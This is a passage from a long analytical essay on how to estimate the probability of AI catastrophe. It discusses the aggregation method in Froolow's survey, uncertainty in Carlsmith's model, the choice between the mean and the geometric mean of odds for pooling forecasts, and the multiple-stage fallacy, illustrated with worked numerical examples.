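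One commenter illustrated the problem with two imaginary forecasters, Aida and Bjorn. Aida gives each of six steps a 10% chance, so her overall risk estimate is one in a million. Bjorn gives each step 99%, so his is 94%. If the two are equally likely to be right, the risk is about 47%. Picking each step's probability at random from one of the two forecasters instead produces 64 equally likely combinations, only two of which match either forecaster's views. The mean risk across all 64 is 2.6%, and the median is about 0.1%.

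Updating at each step also gives 47%. If the first step happens, your confidence in Bjorn rises from 50% to 91%, because he expected it and Aida didn't. Random mixing leaves out this updating, so it gives Aida's view of the sixth step as much weight as Bjorn's, even after five events she thought very unlikely have happened.

Froolow called this the strongest argument against the method. Froolow had found more correlations between the answers than chance would produce, mostly involving the question about alignment, but thought them too weak to change the conclusion. In reply to the comparison in the table, Froolow estimated that mixing might have lowered the result by about half, which seemed tolerable when the inputs were uncertain by a factor of ten or more. For Aida and Bjorn, Froolow preferred the geometric mean of odds, which gives 0.4%, because 47% hardly reflects how extreme Aida's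 view is.

Halving the result is a large effect for an essay about whether the risk is above or below 3%, and it is easy to avoid by keeping each respondent's answers together. Mixing answers from different respondents could still be useful if the correlations came from bad reasoning, for example if some people gave gloomy answers to every question without thinking. A commenter raised this possibility, and the survey can't rule it out. But each answer after the first is a conditional probability, which the respondent gave assuming the earlier steps had happened as they imagined. Someone else may have imagined those steps quite differently, so a chain that combines both people's answers may not describe a coherent set of beliefs.

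The last row of the table also shows a tension within the survey. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers gives an average of 2.3%, while the same kind of average for their direct answers is 23.2%. Froolow had found the respondents fairly consistent because the direct figure was close to 18.7%, but that 18.7% came from averaging each step across respondents before multiplying. Some respondents' own answers must multiply to far less than the overall risk they gave directly.

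### The effect of a few low answers

Another commenter worried that the 1.6% might be due to a few careless or extreme respondents, and suggested leaving out the most extreme answers. Froolow removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, about four at each end. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%, and very low forecasts became much less common.

Mixing respondents' answers spreads extreme answers across more forecasts. If one of the 42 respondents gives very low answers to three questions, they affect only one of the 42 personal forecasts, or 2.4%, but about 7% of the synthetic forecasts will contain at least one of them. Froolow counted 19 answers below 10%, which came from ten respondents. Those ten are 24% of the respondents, but at least 37% of the synthetic forecasts will contain one of their low answers. One such answer is usually enough to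 put the product under 3%.

Froolow accepted this as an important limitation that the essay had overlooked. After the trimming, only the question of whether an AGI could disempower humanity still had answers that differed by a factor of ten or more, so the method had much less uncertainty to work with. Froolow also doubted that the trimming was justified. Even after a clinical trial, researchers may be unsure whether a cancer drug works much better than other drugs or no better at all, and Froolow would be surprised if people knew more than that about nearly every step towards an AI catastrophe.

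That is a fair reason to keep the low answers. A respondent who thinks a step is very unlikely may be right, and to delete the answer is to assume it is wrong. Still, the 1.6% represents the survey as a whole poorly, since trimming about four answers at each end of each question can change it fourfold.

### Is disagreement the same as uncertainty?

Both checks depend on the assumption that the spread of answers measures how uncertain a forecaster should be. Froolow thought this assumption was the weakest part of the essay, and the spread could be too wide or too narrow.

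The spread of estimates could be too wide because respondents understood the questions differently, which adds variation without adding information about AI. Froolow found that respondents had different ideas of what "alignment" meant, and that some assumed no other disaster would come first while others allowed for one.

The range of estimates from a survey of AI enthusiasts could be too narrow, because people who read the same websites may share the same mistakes, and their answers can't reflect an objection that none of them has thought of. Sandberg and colleagues thought that published estimates for the Drake equation also covered too small a range. Their own wider ranges raised the chance that we are alone from 30% to 52%.

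The spread of answers also doesn't capture uncertainty that everyone shares. Suppose all 42 people put a step at 50% because they are torn between thinking it almost certain and thinking it almost impossible. Their answers would be identical, and the method would treat the 50% as exact. It would do the same if they all thought the step depended on a fair coin toss. As one commenter pointed out, the method can't distinguish these cases, though more research could settle only the first.

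Forecasters can use other people's answers to judge how far their own estimates might move, but they would have to decide how much each person knows and whether they reached their views independently. Picking respondents at random gives them all the same influence on every question, and few people would weight them equally after reading the respondents' reasons.

Commenters also compared the 1.6% with other surveys. In Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, the lowest figure from the 44 respondents was 1.9%. Froolow acknowledged that nearly everyone in the new survey had also put the risk above 1.6%, but said that scientists had been just as united in overestimating the number of alien civilisations before they took uncertainty seriously. The comparison with alien civilisations would work only if both calculations were meant to answer the same kind of question.

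### Adding uncertainty to Carlsmith's numbers

The MTAIR project (Modelling Transformative AI Risk) looked at the same effect using Analytica, Lumina's modelling software. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) describes an interactive version of Carlsmith's model that lets users choose how uncertain the inputs are. Users can put a logit-normal distribution around each of Carlsmith's six original probabilities, with the original figure as the median, and then widen all six distributions together.

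With no uncertainty, the risk is 5%. As the distributions widen, the mean hardly changes, but the median falls to about 0.75% and keeps falling. Eventually the 75th percentile falls too.

Adding uncertainty lowers the mean risk slightly, from 5.1% for Carlsmith's original product to about 4.8% with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. This happens because the model holds each input's median fixed, which moves its mean towards 50%. The drop is small because two of the premises are at 40%, so their means rise while those of the other four fall. The MTAIR team notes that fixing the means instead removes the drop completely.

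The team points out that if the fall in the median were a real fall in risk, then, oddly, being less sure about AI would make the world safer, and research that reduced our uncertainty would make catastrophe more likely. It also notes that a model in which survival has many requirements would produce the opposite result. The team didn't build one, but its results can be worked out from the first model. If Carlsmith's six probabilities were the probabilities of six requirements for survival, adding uncertainty would lower the median chance of survival from 5% to 0.75% and raise the median risk from 95% to more than 99%. The mean would again stay about the same.

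*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes this as an effect of framing, which could be misleading. As shown earlier, rewording Carlsmith's premises as six defences leaves every draw unchanged, whether or not the inputs are uncertain. The reversal happens only when the modeller replaces Carlsmith's claim about the world with a different one, that survival requires all six conditions. The article's claim that uncertainty lowers the median of a product whatever the shape of the distributions is also too strong. With lognormal inputs and fixed medians, the median of the product stays the same.

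Ignorance can also raise an estimate. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) discusses a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which humanity has several layers of protection. Grossi argues that someone with no reason to prefer one probability over another should put the chance of doom higher than it first seems, because of how the layers relate to each other. Froolow reaches the opposite conclusion using a method that leaves out such relationships.

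### "Are we alone?" and "How likely is catastrophe?"

The Drake equation and Carlsmith's model both multiply uncertain factors, and in both cases uncertainty lowers the median and leaves the mean roughly unchanged. But the product in the Drake equation is a number of civilisations, while the product in Carlsmith's model is the probability of catastrophe, which is what people want to know.

To find the chance that we are alone, one has to work out the chance of an empty galaxy for each possible N and then average those chances:

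P(no civilisations) = E[e^−N]

The chance that the galaxy is empty depends mostly on how often N, the number of civilisations, is close to zero. Spreading out the possible values of N can therefore raise that chance enormously without changing the mean of N. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes this as a question about a quantile, because the answer is the share of the distribution that lies below one civilisation.

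For AI, let p be the product of the six conditional probabilities in one draw. The chance of catastrophe in that draw is simply p, so the overall chance is

P(catastrophe) = E[p]

The overall chance of catastrophe is the mean of the possible risks, and independent uncertainty doesn't change it if the input means stay the same. In Alexander's coin example, the average of 5 billion civilisations is little help in judging whether any exist. But if the coin determines whether the risk from AI is 3% or 33%, the chance of catastrophe is the mean, 18%.

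Froolow's finding that about half the forecasts are below 3% does address how likely the risk is to be small, which is the same kind of question as "are we alone?" This can help in deciding what to investigate. In one of the replies, Froolow described a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. The owner then learns that the chance is 50% if an electrician called Smith did the wiring and 1% otherwise. Finding out who did the wiring is very useful, because the owner should rewire or sell a house with a 50% risk and can mostly stop worrying about one with a 1% risk. Until the owner finds out, though, the chance of a fire this year is still 10%.

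Froolow drew a similar lesson for AI, recommending more research into whether we live in a high-risk or low-risk world. Judging by the survey, the most useful thing to learn was whether people could contain an AGI that tried to take power. This advice doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure and would make as much sense with a mean risk of 9.65% or 17.3%.

The result for aliens does carry over to one kind of AI risk model, which estimates the chance that at least one of many AI systems will cause a catastrophe. This is like estimating the chance of at least one civilisation among 100 billion stars. In both cases, uncertainty about a rate shared by all the stars or systems makes it more likely that there will be no civilisation or no catastrophe. In the toy galaxy, it cuts the chance of at least one civilisation from near certainty to 79%. For the 20 AI systems described earlier, each with an average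 risk of 5%, it could cut the chance of a catastrophe from 64% to as little as 5%.

Carlsmith's model and Froolow's survey each follow a single chain of events, so neither includes repeated chances of catastrophe that a shared unknown could affect. Froolow listed the assumption that only one AGI is ever invented as a weakness of the essay, and later built a separate, time-dependent model. Allowing for more systems would raise the risk above that of a single system, by an amount that depends on how much of the danger the systems share.

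## Which single number should stand for a range of possible risks?

If the numbers in a range are possible levels of risk, and one of them is correct, their mean is the overall chance of catastrophe and the right number for any decision that depends on that chance. The case for using the geometric mean of odds is stronger when the numbers are different people's forecasts of the same event. Much of the argument about Froolow's 1.6% came from confusing these two cases.

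### Three averages of the same five numbers

The five equally credible views from earlier put a risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 40%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that taking the geometric mean of odds is equivalent to taking an ordinary average of the log-odds.

| Change to the five views | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 12% | 5.9% |
| The lowest is one in a million instead of 1% | 5% | 11.8% | 1.0% |
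| The highest is 90% instead of 40% | 5% | 22% | 9.6% |
| The highest is 99.9999% instead of 40% | 5% | 24% | 52% |

The median is the same in every row. The mean can't fall below 11.8% however low the lowest view goes, because the other four contribute that much. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so one nearly certain person can move the geometric mean of odds almost anywhere.

### A bet on two coins

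A commenter on Froolow's essay proposed a bet where the choice of average matters. You win $80 if two coins both land heads, and lose $20 otherwise. The first coin is fair. The second has either a 2% or a 98% chance of landing heads, and you think both are equally likely. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with a mean of 25%.

At 25%, the bet gains $5 on average (25% × $80 − 75% × $20). The geometric mean of the odds for 1% and 49% corresponds to a probability of about 9%, at which the bet would lose $11 on average, so someone using that figure would refuse it. The median doesn't give a single number, since any number between 1% and 49% divides the two cases equally.

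Suppose 1,000 people take the bet, each with a second coin picked separately. About 250 of them win, and the group gains about $5,000. If they all use the same second coin, the group either loses about $19,000 or gains about $29,000, which still averages to a gain of $5,000. Someone who thought the chance was 9% would be willing to sell tickets for 15 cents that pay a dollar if both coins land heads, and would lose an average of 10 cents per ticket.

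A cautious person might still refuse the bet because they can't afford to lose $20, but that doesn't change their chance of winning.

### The case for the geometric mean of odds

Froolow defended the geometric mean of odds by citing Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who recommends it as the default for combining forecasts. Sevilla mainly worries that the ordinary mean wastes information from people who have good reason to be confident. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and an insider gives it 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 5%, and would still be about 5% if the insider had said 1 in 10,000. The geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.0% to 0.3%.

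That is an advantage only if the extreme forecast is well founded, which you can't tell from the numbers alone. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay defending the ordinary mean, imagined asking ten people about a lottery ticket. Nine give it 1 chance in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. Another commenter kept the numbers but changed the question to whether you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine people guess from the length of the sequence. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. In this case, even the mean is much too low.

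Sevilla also likes that the geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether you combine forecasts before or after updating them on new evidence. Suppose two forecasters give an event 10% and 50%, which combine to 25%. They then see evidence that both consider three times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Their forecasts rise to 25% and 75%, which combine to 50%. Updating the combined 25% directly also gives 50%. With the ordinary mean, averaging first gives 56%, while updating first gives 50%.

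A critic replied that the evidence should also change how much you trust each forecaster. If the evidence has a 60% chance of appearing when the event is coming and a 20% chance when it isn't, the forecaster who said 50% gave it a 40% chance of appearing, and the other gave it 24%. Weighting their updated forecasts in that proportion gives 56%, the same result as averaging the original forecasts and then updating. The ordinary mean is consistent as long as the weights are updated too.

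The geometric mean of odds can also give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The rule gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Forecasters can rescale the results to total 100%, but the answer then depends on how they divide up the outcomes. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives an example with two forecasts for three outcomes, one of 60%, 36% and 4% and the other of 75%, 5% and 20%. Combining and rescaling them gives the first outcome 75%, but the same rule would have given it 68% if the question had been only whether that outcome would happen. A combined estimate of AI risk could likewise depend on how many ways of surviving the survey listed.

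### Tests on real forecasts

Sevilla's best evidence is a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues, who combined forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median. An "extremised" version, which pushes the combined odds further from even, did better still. One explanation is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence, and so is more cautious than the group as a whole should be.

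A reader of Sevilla's work tested the same rules on about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus.

| Brier score | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasts weighted equally | 0.138 | 0.134 | 0.130 |
| Recent forecasts weighted more | 0.122 | 0.121 | 0.116 |

The geometric mean of odds scored better than the mean in both rows, but giving recent forecasts more weight helped about twice as much as switching from the mean. Part of its advantage may come from correcting for forecasters' excessive caution, since it usually gives more extreme answers than the mean. When Sevilla extremised both averages by whatever amount worked best for each, their Brier scores were equal. The geometric mean of odds still did better on a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Sevilla chose those amounts with hindsight, so the comparison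 is only suggestive.

In a more recent test of AI forecasters, *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used 70 language models to examine whether two weaker models together could match the best single model in their group. Among 1,121 pairs, the ordinary mean succeeded 6.2% of the time and the geometric mean of odds 4.6%. The order reversed when pairs that came within 5% of the best model's score also counted as successes, with 30.8% for the mean and 33.5% for the geometric mean of odds. Under the original criterion, learning each model's weight from a separate set of questions raised the mean's success rate from 6.2% to 28.1%, but raised the rate for the geometric mean of odds only from 4.6% to 7.5%.

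The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable choice for combining ordinary forecasts, though it beats other methods only slightly and not consistently. Nobody can learn weights for forecasters of AI catastrophe in the same way, because there are no resolved cases.

### Ord's objections

The philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote the paper on the Fermi paradox, thought Sevilla's default could lead to bad decisions. In one of his examples, you choose between 10 units of value for certain and a gamble that might give you 500. One expert puts the chance of winning at 10% and another at 0.1%. The mean is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25 units. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1%, which makes it worth about 5, so you would turn it down.

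If the second expert says one in a billion instead, the arithmetic mean hardly changes. But someone using the geometric mean of odds would refuse the gamble even for a prize of 500,000, although one expert still gives a 10% chance of winning. If the second expert says zero, that person would refuse the gamble however large the prize.

Another of Ord's examples shows that every kind of average can give the wrong answer. A dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and the king wins. You ask the first two players, who have each seen only their own card, how likely the third is to win, and both say 50%. Any average of their answers is also 50%, but their answers show that neither has the king, so the third player is certain to win.

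Sevilla accepted that the ordinary mean is right for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, such as a forecast that assumes advanced AI will come from today's methods and one that assumes it will come from copying human brains. He still preferred the geometric mean of odds for combining forecasts from experts who had each considered all the arguments, but said the examples had made him much less confident about it.

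### What the numbers represent

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows when each rule gives exactly the right probability. Suppose one source gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and another gives it 80%.

- The claim may be about "Cambridge", with a 30% chance of being true if that means the English city and 80% if it means the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, the answer is the mean, 55%.
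- The sources may have independent evidence about the same claim, and both may have started from 50%. Their odds should then be multiplied, which gives 63%.
- They may have independent evidence but exaggerate it, each reporting log-odds twice as large as the evidence justifies. The geometric mean of odds corrects this exactly and gives 57%.

The differences grow when the sources agree. If both give 80%, the mean and the geometric mean of odds are also 80%. But if the sources used independent evidence and each started from 50%, the right answer is 94%.

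*Average probabilities, not log odds* goes too far in saying that averaging log-odds is never correct, since Tammet and colleagues identify cases where it is. Averaging log-odds can also be a better approximation than averaging probabilities. One commenter simulated experts who follow the same stream of news but stop at different, unknown times. The more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who stopped later and knew more, and averaging log-odds was more accurate than averaging probabilities.

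The mean is the right summary for both the draws in a Monte Carlo run of Carlsmith's model and Froolow's synthetic forecasts, because both are like the two readings of "Cambridge". Someone could defend the geometric mean of odds as a way to combine 42 people's considered opinions, but that is a different question.

### When the mean is not enough

Even the correct mean risk isn't enough to answer every question. Ord imagined an institution with an annual chance of failure that one expert puts at 10% and another at 0.1%. If the experts are equally likely to be right, its chance of failing this year is 5.05%. Its expected life is 10 years if the first expert is right and 1,000 years if the second is, which average to 505 years. A constant annual risk of 5.05% would instead give an expected life of about 20 years. The correct method is to calculate the quantity of interest under each view and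 then average the results.

The distribution also shows how useful it would be to learn more. In Froolow's house example, the yearly risk of fire was 50% if Smith did the wiring, 1% if not, and 10% overall, which means there was about an 18% chance that Smith did it. Suppose a fire would cost the owner $300,000, and that for $20,000 the owner could rewire the house and reduce the risk to 1%. Counting only the coming year, the expected costs are:

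| What the owner does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $30,000 |
| Rewires without finding out who did the wiring | $23,000 |
| Finds out first, and rewires only if it was Smith | $6,700 |

Finding out is therefore worth up to about $16,300. Information has this kind of value only if it could change what someone does. If the two possible risks were 9% and 11% instead, the overall risk could still be 10%, but the owner would rewire either way, so the information would be worth nothing.

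As time passes, we also learn more about who did the wiring. After a year without a fire, the chance that Smith did it falls to about 10%, and the risk of a fire in the next year falls to 6%. After a fire, the chance that Smith did the wiring rises to about 92%.

Froolow wanted funders to think about AI in the same way. In a high-risk world, people might give up much of the economic benefit of AGI to avoid losing control of it. In a low-risk world, they might treat it as governments treat natural pandemics, with light precautions and a huge response if something goes wrong. A policy designed for the average risk might suit neither world. But separating the two worlds helps only if someone can find out which one we are in before choosing a policy, and AI has no check equivalent to finding out who did the wiring.

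### What the distribution ranges over

The commenter who proposed the two-coin bet also argued that a distribution of risks can't guide action by itself, because the same overall risk can be divided in many ways. Suppose someone picks an urn at random and draws a ball from it, with a 10% overall chance that the ball is dangerous. Every urn might contain about 10% dangerous balls, or a few might contain almost nothing but dangerous balls.

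One way to reduce the danger is to improve whichever urn comes up, for example by halving the odds of drawing a dangerous ball from it. Another is to make sure the safer kind of urn comes up.

| Chance of a dangerous ball | Risk after halving the odds in every urn | Risk if the safer kind of urn always comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1%, equally likely | 5.3% | 9.9% |
| 1% or 19%, equally likely | 5.5% | 1% |
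| 0.1% (nine urns in ten) or 99.1% (one in ten) | 9.9% | 0.1% |

In the last row, improving the urns barely helps, because most are already safe and the rest are nearly hopeless, but controlling which urn comes up removes almost all the risk. In the first row, the reverse is true. Without knowing which step they could influence, someone who saw only the distribution couldn't tell whether the last row was a reason to give up or to act.

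The commenter applied this to Froolow's question about whether aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI. Suppose a quarter of experts say this is almost certainly false and three quarters say it is almost certainly true. The survey answers would look the same whether the difficulty is a fixed fact about the technology or depends on who builds AGI. If it is fixed, more work on alignment might achieve little, whichever group of experts is right. If it depends on the builder, alignment might be easy for a few well-funded developers with their own safety teams but nearly impossible for the many smaller groups that would build AGI if they could. Limiting who can build it could then move the world from the dangerous case to the safe one.

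## Does splitting a forecast into stages bias it?

Splitting a forecast into stages doesn't bias it if the forecaster gets every conditional probability right, because the chain rule is exact. But Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) that people get those probabilities wrong in a consistent direction. He gave that name to the mistake of listing the stages an event must pass through, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying them to get a small number.

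Yudkowsky, who works with Soares and shares his pessimism about AI, argues that splitting a forecast into many stages tends to make the final probability too low. If he is right, Carlsmith's estimate of the risk is probably too low. But a model like Soares's, where humanity has to pass many stages to survive, could underestimate the chance of survival and so make the risk look too high.

### Six stages for Donald Trump

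Yudkowsky's main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for US president. Silver thought Trump had to pass six stages, which *Multiple stage fallacy* lists as "free-for-all", "heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "winnowing", "delegate accumulation" and "endgame". He gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each stage, and so at most about a 1.6% chance (0.5⁶) of passing all six.

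By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages, and traders on prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 74%. Silver's figures for the last two stages implied 25%. Yudkowsky described three errors that can produce a gap like this.

Yudkowsky thinks the most important error is updating too little on the earlier stages. When Silver judged whether Trump would collect enough delegates, he was probably picturing the Trump of August 2015, not one who had already won a string of primaries. Yudkowsky thinks people make this error even when they know the probabilities should be conditional, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than seeing it happen.

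Forecasters also overlook other routes to the outcome, so they treat optional stages as required. Yudkowsky didn't think this mattered much in Silver's forecast, although Trump skipped the sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, because he had already won enough delegates.

The remaining error is choosing probabilities too close to the middle of the scale. For the market price to be right, Trump needed something like a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and then an 80% chance of getting through the convention. Anyone who had offered those figures without a market to support them would have sounded overconfident. But a forecaster who never goes above 80% can't give any ten-stage event more than an 11% chance, and someone who wants a lower estimate can get one by adding stages.

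Trump's win doesn't show that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The market price is better evidence, but only about the last two stages. Replacing Silver's 25% for those stages with 74%, and keeping 50% for each of the first four, raises the total from 1.6% to 4.6%. The total could still have been 1.6% if Trump's chance of passing each of the first four had been about 38%. Traders in March also knew how Trump had been winning, not just that he had passed four stages.

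*A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) suggested that Silver could have checked his estimate in 2015 by adding up the candidates' chances. The 17 original candidates all faced much the same stages. If each had a 1.6% chance, their chances would add up to 27%, yet one of them was almost certain to win. An even split would have given each about 6%, and Trump was ahead in the polls. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* adds that the choice of six stages was arbitrary. With each stage at 50%, Trump's chance would have been 6% with four stages and 0.8% with seven.

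*The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports Silver's later explanation that he had used no formal model and had expressed his own subjective odds as percentages. He came to think that 10% to 12% would have been a fairer starting point. Counting the six or eight earlier candidates he considered similar to Trump, all of whom had lost, gives roughly that figure without any stages. If every success rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely at the start, the chance that the next candidate wins after n losses is 1/(n + 2), which is 12.5% after six losses and 10% after eight.

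Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, was unimpressed by the new number. He had forecast the race from polls alone, and he doubted that Silver would have revised anything if Trump had lost.

### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky was much harsher about Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who had estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him by listing about 30 things that could go wrong. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Yudkowsky called Kaufman's estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy.

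In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) answered each charge. He had explained in a footnote that his probabilities were conditional. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business excluded cases where society collapsed first. He had also thought it unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a world that reached that stage would probably have very cheap computers. He knew of other routes to revival, but gave the most obvious one, repairing the frozen body, less than a 0.1% chance. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided before building the model what probability would persuade him to sign up.

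He did accept part of the criticism. He thought people should take such predictions less seriously because it is very hard to imagine having watched several unlikely steps succeed. The first version of his model also had so many entries for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. He reduced that figure in a later version.

One commenter gave an example of how much the later probabilities might need updating. The commenter read Kaufman as giving about a 3% chance that he would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that did happen, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a big, successful industry, which would make nearly all of the later obstacles less serious too. Working this out for 30 steps would be daunting.

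Kaufman thinks that splitting a forecast into stages is usually a good idea. Businesses do it to predict how many people who see an offer will end up buying, and he says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But unlike AI forecasters, businesses can measure the rate at each step among people who completed the previous one, so they don't have to imagine the conditional rates. Kaufman's readers also mentioned the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. One participant said the top forecasters there used stages all the time.

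Several readers objected to the word "fallacy" because it lets people dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it. In a later discussion, one commenter joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule is false. Another commenter, presumably also joking, multiplied six probabilities to argue that forecasts with six or more stages are nearly always far too low.

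### The pull towards the middle

Suppose catastrophe requires six steps, each with a true probability of 95%, and a cautious forecaster puts each at 86%. The true risk is 73.5%, but the forecaster gets 40.5%. Now suppose survival requires six safeguards to all work, with the same true and estimated probabilities. The true risk is 26.5%, but the forecaster gets 59.5%. The same caution leads the forecaster to underestimate the risk in the first case and overestimate it in the second.

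Reporting 95% as 86% shrinks the log-odds by 38%. Shrinking the log-odds of other probabilities by the same proportion turns 80% into about 70%, and 20% into about 30%.

| True probability of each step | Reported probability | Risk if catastrophe needs all six: true, then reported | Risk if survival needs all six: true, then reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 73.5%, 40.5% | 26.5%, 59.5% |
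| 80% | 70% | 26.2%, 11.8% | 73.8%, 88.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.6%, 1.6% | 98.4%, 98.4% |
| 20% | 30% | 0.006%, 0.07% | 99.99%, 99.93% |

The error reverses in the last row, where the steps are unlikely. The pull towards the middle raises the probability of each step, so the forecaster's product is eleven times too high. Silver's stages were all at 50%, so correcting for this pull would not change them, and any error in his figures would have had another cause.

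Carlsmith gives four of his six premises probabilities above 50% and the other two 40%. If he had shrunk the log-odds of all six toward 50% by 38%, multiplying them by 1.62 would reverse the error. The four higher probabilities would rise, for example from 80% to 90%, and the two at 40% would fall to 34%. The total would go from 5.1% to 5.6%, so this error could explain only a small part of any underestimate.

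One commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that people are too cautious, and worried more about overconfidence based on flimsy models. But the same forecast can be both too cautious and overconfident. Someone who, out of caution, sets the probability of each of ten likely steps too low will end up much too confident that at least one of them will fail.

### Correlated answers from Carlsmith's reviewers

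It is harder to measure whether people update too little. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) looked for signs of this in the probabilities that Carlsmith's reviewers gave his premises. It converted the probabilities to log-odds and calculated the correlation between each pair of premises across reviewers.

Most of the correlations were positive. Reviewers who thought alignment would be hard also tended to think that power-seeking systems would go on to disempower humanity, and those who saw strong incentives to build advanced AI tended to expect dangerous deployments. The author suggested that general habits of thought explain this pattern. For example, someone who expects sudden jumps in many areas may expect them both in how AI systems behave and in how quickly they gain power.

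The sample is much too small to prove this, and the author said it deserved almost no trust. With ten reviewers, for instance, two unrelated sets of answers would typically have a correlation of about 0.33, positive or negative. The six premises form 15 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent evidence, because one reviewer who is pessimistic about every premise can raise all the correlations at once. The author also left out one reviewer and had to fit Soares's answers, which used different steps, to Carlsmith's premises.

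Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that any reviewer had updated too little, because two people with different but consistent views of AI will give correlated answers, as Aida and Bjorn did. The author's main argument is that if three steps you thought unlikely happen, the people who expected them probably understand something you don't, so you should move towards their estimate for the fourth step even if you can't follow their reasoning.

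The author compares this to an investor who loses money trading Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday, the investor should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, however good the reasons seem. Forecasters who imagine the first three steps happening don't usually imagine that they were wrong to doubt them. The author thinks this oversight is the main reason staged estimates come out too low. They also think neglected routes matter less in Carlsmith's case, since most AI catastrophes would involve nearly all of his premises.

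### The same mistakes in pessimistic arguments

Listing many routes to an outcome can make it look too likely. Suppose a disaster has ten mutually exclusive routes, each with a true probability of 2%. The total is 20%, but a forecaster who puts each route at 5% gets 50%. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum called this a "reverse multiple-stage fallacy". The writer had rarely seen anyone add up the probabilities, and thought people more often just called a case disjunctive, leaving the overestimate implicit.

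Soares's model could instead make survival look too unlikely, because it contains a long chain of requirements for survival. In his post, he expected readers to accuse him of this "dual fallacy". He answered that the requirements are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence. Adding problems to the list therefore can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he has misjudged that competence. He thinks that chance is low, partly because of the US government's response to COVID-19.

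Suppose humanity must meet ten conditions to survive. There is a 5% chance that it is competent enough to have a 95% chance of meeting each one, and otherwise it has only a 30% chance of meeting each. The chance of survival is then about 3%. A forecaster who used the average of 33% for every condition and multiplied would get 0.002%, which is far too low. But a 3% chance of survival still means a 97% risk, so correlation alone doesn't undermine Soares's figure of more than 90%. Whether that figure holds depends on how likely humanity is to be that competent.

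Another objection is that many of Soares's routes to ruin share the premise that alignment is hard. The commenter who raised it agreed with the premise, but thought that sharing it made the routes less disjunctive than they looked. If alignment turns out to be easy, humanity may not need a long lead over careless rivals, or managers who can recognise a fake solution under pressure. If there were a 30% chance that alignment is easy enough to make Soares's other conditions for survival unnecessary, the risk would be at most 70%, no matter how many conditions he added.

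A dialogue on the forum LessWrong makes a similar complaint through two invented characters, the pessimist Doomimir and the more hopeful Simplicia. Doomimir imagines that two dozen things change between the time when people can still correct an AI and when it is too powerful to correct. He says that even if people prepare for most of these changes, some of their solutions will fail on the first real attempt.

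Simplicia asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose the true chance of success is 90%. Someone could divide success into 24 conditions, give each a 95% chance, and arrive at 29%. To reach 90%, they would have to give each condition about 99.6%, which sounds wildly overconfident. She points out that a sceptic could have used the same method to argue that computers would never produce good pictures, since they would have to get hands, birds, composition and colour right. Doomimir replies only that it is a stupid question.

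A reader of the dialogue gave a better answer, which was that nobody made a good image generator at the first attempt. The early ones produced crazy pictures, and developers could keep improving them because a bad picture does little harm. Simplicia's comparison therefore works only if developers can also learn from the failures of powerful AI systems, and Doomimir denies that they can.

Another reader thought it mattered how developers got through the earlier stages. Developers who have prevented every problem so far are more likely to prevent the next one, while those who passed every stage but repeatedly discovered problems and fixed them afterwards are less likely to. Updating on success can therefore raise or lower the probability of a later step.

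### Transformative AGI by 2043

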